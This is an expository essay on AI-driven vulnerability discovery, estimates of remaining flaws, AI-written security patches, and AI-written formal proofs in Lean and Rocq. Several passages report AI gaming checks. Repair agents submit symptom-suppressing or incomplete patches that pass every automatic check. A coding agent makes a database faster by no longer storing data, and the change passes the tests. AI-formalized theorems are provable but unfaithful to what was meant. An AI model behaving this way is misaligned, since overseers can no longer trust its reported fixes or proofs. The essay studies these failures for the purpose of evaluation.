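A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two scanners' successes are independent, but two language models trained on similar text will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose the program has 200 flaws, and neither scanner can detect 100 of them. The scanners could still find 40 and 30 of the other 100, with 12 in common. The formula would again give 100, and nothing in the data would reveal the flaws that neither scanner can detect. The estimate also comes out too low if some flaws are easy for both scanners and others are hard for both, because the overlap is then mostly easy flaws. Category Labs therefore advises caution with such estimates.

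The estimate will instead be too high if one scanner specializes in memory errors and the other in logic errors, because they will find few of the same bugs.

Curl's series of scans can't be used for this calculation, because curl fixed the flaws each scanner found before the next one searched, so later scanners couldn't find them again. Both scanners would have to search the same version. Independent reports of the same flaw could also be used, and Stenberg expected more of these duplicates than usual when curl began accepting reports again in August. Many duplicates might mean that few flaws were left, or just that everyone was using the same models.

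#### Learning from what a search has seen only once

Fuzzing has a related method that works with a single searcher. Marcel Böhme adapted it from ecology in *STADS* (2018). He treats each kind of behavior that a program shows, such as running a particular path through the code, as a species, and each input as a caught animal. A formula developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good then estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behavior as the number of behaviors seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs so far.

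If a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and 20 behaviors have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next input triggers a new behavior is about 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. The fuzzer nearly missed the behaviors it saw only once, so they indicate how many others it did miss.

This lets an engineer estimate the risk that remains after a search finds nothing. If a fuzzer has never made the program crash, the first crash would be a new behavior, so the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher than the chance of any new behavior. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz later found that the simple estimates put the risk much too low for modern fuzzers, which learn as they go and change which inputs they try. An engineer who relied on those estimates might stop testing far too early.

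An AI scanner's correct reports could be used to estimate how often further reports would reveal new flaws. If 100 runs produced 200 correct reports of 35 different flaws, and 10 of those flaws appeared only once, about 5 percent of further correct reports should describe a new flaw. A scanner that reports nothing provides no data for this estimate. A fuzzer's harmless runs still show which paths the program took, but nobody has an established way to count what an AI agent has considered and correctly dismissed.

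#### Why these estimates don't bind an attacker

All of these estimates apply only if the same kind of search continues, but an attacker can search differently. For example, if a fuzzer tested the old binary search only on short lists, the estimated risk from its next input would correctly be almost zero, but an attacker could supply a longer list.

Attackers also learn from what defenders publish. Stenberg says that when curl announces a set of vulnerabilities with their fixes, an "army of AI-using researchers" feeds them into AI models to look for similar mistakes nearby. These researchers report what they find, but an attacker could do the same and keep quiet. Each announcement therefore makes certain flaws much easier to find than average.

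An attacker also needs only one flaw. In the earlier example, where a scanner with 90 percent recall leaves two flaws on average, the chance that at least one remains is 86 percent.

### Whether the defects are finite

Mozilla has reasons beyond a large bug count for thinking that defenders can soon find all the defects in a program like Firefox, though curl's experience may make this view look naive. Firefox's developers designed it in modules so that people could reason about it, and Mozilla infers that people can understand the kinds of flaws it contains. Mozilla had found no category of flaw that expert researchers can find and Mythos Preview cannot, and the model had found no flaw that was beyond an elite researcher. Until 2026, attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on a single bug that no automated tool would reveal to the defenders. That advantage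 shrinks if machines can find the same bugs with little effort.

In this form, the argument requires only that defenders remove flaws faster than developers add them, until the remaining flaws cost an attacker more to find than they are worth. It doesn't require anyone to certify that a program has no flaws.

An AI scanner can recognize every kind of flaw and still miss most individual flaws. Stenberg agrees with Mozilla about the kinds of flaw AI tools find. He wrote in May that they find new instances of familiar errors, and that he had not seen one report a new type. But the flaws that Mythos missed in curl were familiar errors too.

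#### The older dispute

Long before language models, security experts were arguing about whether the supply of software flaws runs out. In May 2014 Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, and the security analyst Dan Geer took up his question in a speech that August. Geer reasoned that each repair removes a noticeable share of the vulnerabilities if they are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense, because an attacker can use another.

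In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined how quickly people discovered vulnerabilities in several operating systems as the software aged. Discoveries should have slowed if the vulnerabilities were running out, but he found no clear sign of a slowdown. He concluded that looking for vulnerabilities might bring too little benefit to be worthwhile.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD and dated each vulnerability to separate flaws in the original code from flaws in later additions. People reported fewer of the original flaws over time, which suggests that the supply was shrinking, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws found during the study.

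Both studies could count only the flaws people had found. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview discovered in OpenBSD in 2026 was in the system for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but it couldn't affect their results because nobody knew about it. Their declining curve may have shown that people were running out of flaws they could find with the tools of the time.

#### What curl and Firefox add

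Curl's record supports Mozilla on one important point. Many of the flaws found in 2026 had been there for years, one of them since 2001, so people are working through an old backlog as well as fixing bugs from recent changes. It is also reassuring that only one of the year's known vulnerabilities was rated high severity. In May, Stenberg wrote that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find as curl fixed the easy ones.

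But the number of vulnerabilities found has not fallen. Curl published 18 in June, ten in September after the month's pause, and at least 22 in October, even though the October release came two weeks early. In June the project expected just over 70 for the whole year, and it had passed that number by November. On October 20, Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that he saw no end to the reports.

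Rising counts don't refute Mozilla either, because people were also searching harder. By May curl was receiving reports at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times the rate of 2024. Fisheries scientists account for changes in effort by measuring the catch per day of fishing instead of the total catch. Similarly, if a scanner with a fixed budget found 40 flaws, then 20, then 10, that would suggest about 10 were left that it could find. Nobody has published such a series for curl. The closest thing to a sign of decline came in November, when curl's maintainers accepted only 5 of the OSS Scanner's 45 claims, all low severity, but they had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

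The 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150 are weaker evidence about how many remain than the large number suggests. They came from what Mozilla called an initial evaluation, and a first search of old code with a much better tool will find many flaws whether few or many are left. If later scans by the same system found far fewer, that would be better evidence that few remain, though it could also mean only that the system had already found all the flaws it could detect.

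Developers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add two a month and all the searching finds 10 percent of the existing flaws each month. The number of undiscovered flaws will then settle at 20, where the two found each month match the two added. Better searching lowers that level, and checking new code before release lowers it further. If the checks catch 90 percent of new flaws, the number settles at two. A small, stable number of undiscovered flaws is probably the best version of Mozilla's hope. Curl already uses AI tools to review proposed changes, and Stenberg says they catch errors that would otherwise have gone in.

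How safe users would be at that level depends on which flaws are left. If attackers use the same models as defenders, users have some protection because the attackers will miss the same flaws. But in August, AISLE found six flaws where Mythos and Codex Security had found none. An attacker whose system also differed from those two could have found them first.

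## Whether AI can vouch for a repair

AI systems now write many of the repairs for flaws that scanners find. Premise 4 is that people can rely on an AI's approval of a repair. Whoever approves a repair certifies that no input triggers the flaw any more and that the rest of the program still works as it should. Both claims cover every possible input, like the claim that a program has no flaws, although they usually concern much less code.

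*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI repair, defines the two conditions exactly. First, no input that triggered the flaw in the old program may cause a sanitizer error in the repaired one. Second, the repaired program must give the same output as a reference version that the researchers repaired correctly by hand, and cause no sanitizer error, on every input the reference version accepts.

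### What the usual checks leave open

Developers normally check a repair automatically in three ways. They build the program, which shows only that the compiler accepts the new code. They rerun the input that triggered the flaw, which shows only that this one input no longer triggers it. They also run the project's tests, which show that the program still does what they check, but the tests may run little of the code that contained the flaw.

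*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP. Its function `range()` lists the values between two end points. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP wrongly classified this mixture of a number and an empty list as text. PHP's developers corrected the classification. A more defensive repair would return an error unless both end points are text. It would stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but it would also reject `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. The three checks can't distinguish these repairs, but a test that PHP's developers added with their fix can, because it checks the exact result of `range(9.9, '0')`.

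### Wrong repairs that passed every check

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens, using the 63 planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. They gave the triggering inputs and the sanitizer's reports to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and to MultiRetrieval, a small AI repair agent from Team Atlanta's system. Two experts then read the repairs that had passed all three automatic checks. They judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 repairs wrong (37.7 percent) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6 percent).

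Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so these rates are out of date, but newer models still make the same kinds of error.

Some repairs suppressed the symptom without correcting its cause. Several of the planted flaws made a program loop forever, and the agents often just added a fixed limit on the number of iterations. Other repairs were incomplete. The networking library Mongoose merges its source files into one before compiling, but the sanitizer's reports named the original files, so the agents repaired those and missed the merged copy.

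A third group of repairs changed what the program does. One repair to the image library libavif stopped a crash but gave pixels at the edges of pictures the wrong colors. A few repairs added new bugs, such as an extra `break` statement in shadowsocks-libev that cut off part of its encoding code. The agents also lacked knowledge of particular projects. In Wireshark, they confused a packet's stated length with the length the program had verified, much the same confusion that caused Heartbleed.

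### How accurate the contestants were

The contest's count of 43 repaired flaws leaves out the wrong repairs that the systems also submitted. Team Atlanta's repairs were right 83.8 percent of the time, Trail of Bits' 79.2 percent, Theori's 31.7 percent and Fuzzing Brain's 23.3 percent. All of Shellphish's repairs were right, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws it happened to repair.

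These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the hand check, which covered only repairs that had passed the automatic checks. The two low scores also come mostly from bursts of invalid repairs on one or two challenges, probably because the systems generated many repairs in parallel without removing duplicates.

The more accurate systems tended to use at least one of three practices: testing a repair against several triggering inputs, fuzzing the repaired program for a few minutes, and having a model take a second look. Zhang and colleagues call this a common factor but don't claim that it caused the higher accuracy. Fuzzing Brain, which had the lowest accuracy of the five, also fuzzed its repaired programs.

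### What newer models get right

PatchBench, published in September 2026, gives better evidence about the first practice, because it applies successive checks to the same repairs. It contains 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose correct repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so that an agent can't just patch the place where the program stopped. They also moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' repairs had been near copies of the developers' own, which suggests that the models remembered them.

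The table shows the share of the 213 flaws for which each agent's repair passed. The researchers generated related triggering inputs by fuzzing the faulty program, starting from the original input. The last column adds the project's tests and the comparison with the reference version. OpenHands is an open-source agent framework, and Atlantis is Team Atlanta's contest system running on newer models.

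| Agent and model | Stops the original input | Stops related inputs too | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Testing repairs with several triggering inputs helps, since about one in six of the Codex repairs that stopped the original input failed on another. The table also shows progress that the usual check, which tests only the original input, would miss. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of repairs that stopped the original input rose by only 2 percentage points, but the share that passed every check rose by 16.

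Of the 207 Codex repairs that stopped the original input, 81 (39 percent) failed a later check. That is close to Claude Code's 37.7 percent in the hand check, but AI repair may still have improved, since PatchBench's flaws are harder by design and these 207 repairs had not yet been run through the project's tests. Because PatchBench's flaws are harder, 59 percent is probably too low an estimate for ordinary flaws. Companies have also released stronger models since.

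About half of the 81 failures were local checks added near the crash. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby language. Mruby passes up to 14 arguments to a function separately and packs 15 or more into a list. One part of its compiler used the wrong threshold, so 15 separate arguments reached code written for a list, and the program read memory it shouldn't have. An agent added a check at the crash site to confirm that the first argument was a list. Similar calls to other functions still caused the error. If the first argument was a list, the program treated it as the complete set of arguments and silently computed a wrong answer.

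When the researchers raised the limit on computing from $5 to $25 per flaw, Codex's success rate rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent. All 11 agents they tested failed to repair the same 67 flaws.

Le and colleagues are more pessimistic about the trend. They collected 112 old bugs whose fixes came with new developer tests, like the one for `range()`. AI repairs usually stopped the triggering input but often failed the developers' tests, and newer models did only slightly better. However, the researchers ran their controlled experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, which is well behind the models in PatchBench. A safe repair can also fail a developer's test because it makes a different design choice.

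Some wrong repairs pass even PatchBench's checks. Shen and colleagues read the Codex repairs that had passed every check and found that 7.1 percent left part of the underlying cause in place. The strictest check also requires a correct repair to compare against, which a project with a newly found flaw doesn't have. Its developers could compare the repaired program with the faulty one instead, but a correct repair sometimes changes the program's behavior on purpose, so somebody has to decide whether each difference is an error.

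### Asking a model to judge the repair

An AI could also read a repair and give a verdict, as the experts did in the hand check. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark of real repairs on which a model's verdict agreed with a careful human reading in 85 percent of cases. Suppose that 60 of 100 repairs are right, and that the model is 85 percent accurate on both right and wrong repairs. It would approve 51 of the right repairs and reject the other 9, and it would also approve 6 of the wrong ones. The model would be a useful filter, because about 89 percent of the approved repairs would be right, compared with 60 percent before, but some wrong repairs would still get through.

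A second verdict on a repair may add little if it comes from a similar model. In *SecProbe* (2026), a test of coding agents, two separate model calls scored each of 353 repairs, and the two scores were within 20 points for 312 of them. An expert settled the disagreements. Similar scores can reflect a shared mistake, and both calls had access to a correct repair.

A person takes about 16 minutes to review a repair, according to a figure cited in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026). At that rate, one person would need about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to review one patch for each of the 948 Linux flaws from OpenAI's run.

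### Repairs in real projects

Reports from companies make AI repair look far more reliable than the benchmarks do. Lbath and colleagues report that only 0.53 percent of the fixes made by OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system that repairs flaws for partner organizations, were rolled back, and they treat this as expert-level performance. But the low figure is better evidence that the repairs left the software working than that they removed the flaws. People roll back a fix when they notice that it has broken something. An incomplete fix may break nothing, and the flaw it leaves behind may go unnoticed for years.

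Human repairs are an imperfect standard too. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes didn't fully remove the vulnerability. Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI repairs in use. Google's agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, but that number, like a count of discovered flaws, doesn't include failures.

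When Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026, many of the reports included a proposed patch. Stenberg, a curl maintainer, wrote that some patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more commonly a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. One report had the problem backwards, so its patch would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg doesn't say how many patches were good or bad, but his account fits the benchmark results. AI can often produce a good repair, but a maintainer still has to work out which repairs are good.

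### Searching for what a repair missed

Other people now use AI to check repairs after a project publishes them. Stenberg says the researchers who feed curl's announcements to their models look for omissions in the fixes and for similar mistakes elsewhere. This is one reason curl began handling minor vulnerabilities in public. He hopes the same checks will now happen before a release, while the maintainers can still correct the fix.

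*Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes a simple case of such an omission in PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents. Its developers repaired a vulnerability by adding a safeguard in two places where the program loads tools, but they missed an equivalent third place. The omission later received its own CVE, which lists it as a way around the first patch.

AI tools seem well suited to finding omissions like this, because the original fix shows them what to look for. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex built a system in one day that searches for variants of past CVEs. The system found new flaws and raised few false alarms. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent meant to trigger known flaws in old versions of programs. Some of its inputs also crashed the repaired versions, and it produced almost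 three times as many such inputs as any other agent in the comparison. Each of these crashes meant that either the repair was incomplete or the agent had found a different flaw.

As with any scan, a second search proves more when it finds something the repair missed than when it finds nothing. But a search that finds nothing deserves more trust when it checks a repair than when it checks a whole program, because the searcher knows which code changed and what kind of mistake to look for.

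The code from before the repair can also serve as a test of the AI, because it contains a known flaw. An AI that finds that flaw might still miss a less obvious way to reach the same error, as PraisonAI's developers did.

Searches of this kind mostly test the first claim behind a repair, that no input triggers the flaw any more. A researcher looking for a way around libavif's patch would have no reason to notice the wrong colors at the edge of a picture. Checking the second claim, that the program still handles ordinary input correctly, requires knowing what the program should do with that input. For most software, nobody has written that down precisely enough for a machine to prove that a repair preserves it.

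## What AI-written proofs certify, and what they leave out

If somebody writes down exactly what a program should do, an AI can write a mathematical proof that the program does it, and a small, separate program can check that proof. Anyone can then confirm that the program has no flaw of the kind the proof rules out without trusting the AI, just as they can confirm a flaw by running an input that triggers it. A machine-checked proof is the strongest form that an AI's approval of a program (premise 4) can take.

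### How a proof assistant works

These proofs are written in proof assistants, which are languages for stating and proving theorems, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Lean can also be used to write ordinary programs. Verification requires a program, a specification, a proof that the program meets the specification, and a checker called the kernel.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a post on a programmer's blog, describes the author's Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a format that stores data in blocks. The program has to read the first byte of a block. If the block were empty, a C program might read whatever lay next in memory, and many newer languages would stop with an error. Lean also lets the programmer prove that the block can't be empty. The specification here is that the block has at least one byte. The proof relies on the reading function always returning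 exactly as many bytes as the program requests, and on the program always requesting one byte for this type of block.

The kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules, no matter who wrote the proof. Only the kernel has to be sound for an accepted proof to be valid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a kernel should have only a few thousand lines, so that people can audit all of it. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can make up nonsense without doing any harm, because the kernel will reject it and the model can try again. Failed attempts don't make the proof that finally passes any less valid.

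Lean can check a proof without anyone reading it, but somebody still has to read the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. A two-line Lean version looks right at first glance, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup> is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. This mistake would be discovered because nobody could prove the false statement. If the mistake had instead made the theorem true but too weak, Lean would have accepted a proof of the wrong theorem.

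### lean-zip and the compressor that does nothing

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran one of the first experiments of this kind on widely used software. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In simplified notation, the theorem is that for every `data` smaller than 2<sup>30</sup> bytes and every compression `level`,

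`decompress(compress(data, level)) = data`

De Moura explains that the size limit of about a gigabyte came from how Claude built the proof. In a newer version of the theorem, shown in slides from Lean's developers, the caller sets the limit.

The theorem that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original covers every file of up to a gigabyte, which no amount of testing could do. But very different pairs of functions satisfy it. If `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged, they would meet the specification without making any file smaller.

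Requiring every compressed file to be smaller than the original wouldn't help, because no program can shrink all files and still recover them. There are 2<sup>n</sup> files of n bits but only 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to share a compressed version. A better specification would describe the compressed format itself. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic later had Claude prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard, RFC 1950.

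The round-trip theorem also doesn't limit how much time or memory lean-zip uses. It doesn't guarantee that other programs can read lean-zip's files, although zlib's tests are good evidence that they can. And it covers only files that lean-zip compressed, not the malformed files an attacker would send, which no compressor would produce.

Tests can have similar gaps. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, a change that passed the tests.

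### What fuzzing found outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in April 2026 when a programmer had Claude attack lean-zip. The programmer first removed every theorem and all the documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which executed the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. It also used sanitizers and static analysis, and wrote 48 hostile files modeled on old zlib vulnerabilities. It found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two other flaws.

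One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. An archive's header gives the size of each file inside, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive with a header that listed several exabytes of content made the program run out of memory and stop.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs need to run. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, much like the sum in the old binary search. The runtime then reads data into a 23-byte space as if it had room for 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes. A crafted archive could trigger this, and the flaw was in every version of Lean up to then.

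The trusted base of lean-zip, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct, includes the runtime, the kernel and the compiler. A proof about source code applies to the running program only if all of these work.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code over 105 million executions is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem. Fuzzers and sanitizers mainly detect crashes and memory errors, and Lean's rules prevent most memory errors whether or not anyone has proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. An unverified rewrite in Lean might have done nearly as well in this test.

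### A false proof that Lean accepted

In September 2026 Lean 4.33.1 put its check marks beside a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was a few lines long. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the trick, which its researchers had discovered while using GPT-5.6 to review code. (Anthropic had recently published a real proof, which took 13 million lines.)

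Lean can establish the result of a calculation in two ways. It can work through the function's logical definition or, if the user writes `native_decide`, compile the function, run it and accept the answer as a fact. The two methods should always agree, but they didn't for one low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely high position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. A user could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it wasn't, and in ordinary logic that contradiction is enough to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

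The compiled string function had failed, and the kernel had worked as designed. `native_decide` records its answer as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. An independent kernel given the same axiom would also accept the false proof, unless someone had configured it to allow only certain axioms. The trick is visible in the list of axioms that Lean prints on request, which here contained three standard axioms and an extra one from `native_decide`.

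Independent kernels do help when the bug is in the kernel itself, as it was in another Lean bug that became known in 2026. Lean's developers host a site where several kernels by different programmers check the same proofs, and if two kernels disagree, at least one is wrong.

Lean's team merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the string flaw about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. Proofs that use only the standard axioms never depended on the compiled function. But people who run a verified Lean program normally have to compile it first, so they still have to trust the compiler even if the proof is perfect.

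### Proofs about code already in use

Claude wrote lean-zip from scratch in Lean, but most existing software is written in other languages. A tool or a person has to translate that software into Lean before anyone can prove theorems about it, and the translation can introduce mistakes.

The company Runtime Verification has done this for part of Binder, which carries messages between apps and system services on more than three billion Android devices. Developers had rewritten Binder's Linux driver in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Rust programs can still "panic", or stop when something goes wrong, and a panic in an operating system's kernel can crash the whole device. Klaus (2026) reports in *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* that her team first asked the maintainers what would be worth proving. Binder's maintainer named two properties: no input from an app may cause a panic,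 and when the driver cleans up objects, it must undo exactly what it set up.

The team proved the first property for the deserializer, the code that turns raw bytes from an app into structured objects. For every possible input, it returns either a valid object or an error. The tools Charon and Aeneas translated the Rust code into Lean, and AI systems wrote proofs where they could. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes the same method for cryptographic code.

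Aeneas couldn't translate one feature of the driver, a region of memory that the code can interpret as several types of data. The team replaced it with an array of 40 bytes and added automatic checks that each field sits where it does in the real driver. The proof is therefore about a slightly modified program. It also assumes one fact about how Rust reports the sizes of data types. The second property depends on code the team hadn't yet translated.

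Another approach is to prove theorems about the compiled program, the bytes that the processor executes. We then don't have to trust the compiler, because any mistake it made is in the bytes being examined, but the proof needs an exact model of the processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes what the two companies believe is the first published proof of this kind about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor type in most PCs.

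MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) went further and used Claude Code to verify the entire kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. Their paper, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verifies it on a detailed model of a RISC-V computer. Their main theorem guarantees that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This holds however the work of the processor's eight cores interleaves, and even if the power fails partway through.

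A system that never printed anything would also satisfy this theorem, just as the useless compressor satisfies lean-zip's. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this and note that running xv6 shows that it prints. The theorem also does not establish whether one process can spy on another's data.

The work on xv6 found 11 bugs in the system, including some that would crash it. It also found a bug in the RISC-V model, which comes from the organization that maintains the standard, and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean. A proof that relied on the faulty model could have been valid and still wrong about real processors.

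### The largest proofs and what they cost

The largest AI verification effort published by late 2026 appears to be a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

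The researchers took their specifications from existing harnesses in Google's OSS-Fuzz service. Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input below a size limit, whereas a fuzzer would only try many inputs. The limit is 64 megabytes, and the proofs assume a modeled RISC-V and Linux environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET reports that while working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

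The proofs settle questions about these entry points that years of fuzzing without a crash could not. But they cover only the code that the harnesses reach, which in GStreamer, for example, was about 19 percent. They also apply to RISC-V versions of the libraries, while most people run versions compiled for x86 or Arm processors.

The table compares a few projects from before and after AI agents. The older figures come from *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

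| Project | Proof completed | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a C compiler | 2005 | 42,000 | About 3 person-years |
| seL4, an operating system kernel | 2009 | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| Safety checker for the Move language | 2026 | 39,000 | 27 working days, with Claude |
| xv6, an operating system kernel | 2026 | 1.6 million | 102 days, with Claude |

The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. If MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on the xv6 proof every day, they spent about seven person-months on it, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because seL4's developers were pioneers, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on existing theories and models. The two also guided the agents closely, with prompts totaling about three times the length of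 their paper. According to an estimate in the slides, the work on the Move checker would have taken five to six months without AI.

Small proofs are now very cheap. ImperialViolet reports that several language models took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription to prove that the decompressor builds its decoding tables correctly. They had to change the code to make it easier to prove, and the finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a nearly automatic system that produced more than 1,200 checked theorems about three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

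The cost of AI-written proofs is still falling. *RAIN* (2026) presents an agent specialized in Rocq proofs. On a sample of existing theorems, the agent succeeded about as often as general coding agents but cost 48.8 percent less than Claude Code running a DeepSeek model and 17.3 percent less than OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4.

But checking isn't always easy. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory. The check eventually ran on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

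### Whether the difficulty has only moved

De Moura and Kleppmann both expect software development to change as proofs become easier to produce. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code to handwritten code if the AI can prove its code correct. De Moura expects engineers to spend more of their time on specifications, which he considers easier to write than fast code.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reply in *The proof is in the spec* that a valid proof can still rely on the wrong model of a program or establish the wrong property. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in this area, but much of their evidence comes from other people's benchmarks.

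In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of Raft, the published algorithm that etcd uses. This description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code. Across leading models, the formal descriptions were nearly 100 percent correct in syntax but only about 46 percent consistent with the code they were meant to describe.

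The formal statement of a theorem can also be wrong. In one test, an AI translated into Lean the false claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) But the AI made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem. In another study, 89.5 percent of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original. Asking a second AI to review the statements is only a partial remedy. In a study of specifications for Rust programs, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

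Readers can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of these, the Lean code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

One way to reduce the problem is to use a simple program as the specification for a complicated one. De Moura suggests writing a slow version that is obviously correct and having AI prove that a fast version always gives the same result. Morrison's team is doing this with lean-zip. The method works well for compression, where a published standard defines the right answer, but the slow version of a payroll system would still have to reflect what the company wants.

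Whether AI has made certification easy therefore depends on the property. Almost everyone wants programs not to crash or misuse memory, so Anthropic could apply one kind of specification to 123 libraries without asking what each library was for. Premise 4 is well supported for these properties, as long as the trusted base is correct. For properties that depend on a program's purpose, AI has removed much of the labor of proving, but people still have to decide what to prove and check that the formal statement matches it. Maintainers face much the same task when they judge whether an AI-reported bug is a vulnerability.

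### Category Labs' trials

A specification can be useful before anyone has proved anything. Category Labs, the blockchain company whose model found a bug only when asked for a counterexample, published trials that test this.

Its blockchain, Monad, accepts transactions a few blocks before it executes them, so it must ensure in advance that senders will still be able to pay their fees. If one couldn't, the whole network would halt. Roughly speaking, a rule keeps 10 units of Monad's currency in each account to cover fees. The company proved that under its design senders can pay the fee for every accepted transaction.

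The table shows the trials for two flaws. The first was in a planned feature that would let users change the size of their reserve after a delay. For a few blocks after a user raised their reserve, the network could accept a transaction that couldn't be paid for.

The second is the bug already mentioned, which crashed a computer on the test network. Monad runs transactions in parallel using provisional balances. Each transaction is supposed to record what it assumed about those balances, so the system can rerun it if the assumption turns out to be false. The code for the reserve rule read a balance without properly recording its assumption.

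| Flaw | Date (2026) | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed reserve change | January | GPT-5.2 | Design and prove an alternative in Rocq, then look for a counterexample to the original | Found |
| Delayed reserve change | March | GPT-5.4 | Ordinary review | Found |
| Delayed reserve change | March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary review | Missed |
| Delayed reserve change | March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempt a Rocq proof | Found |
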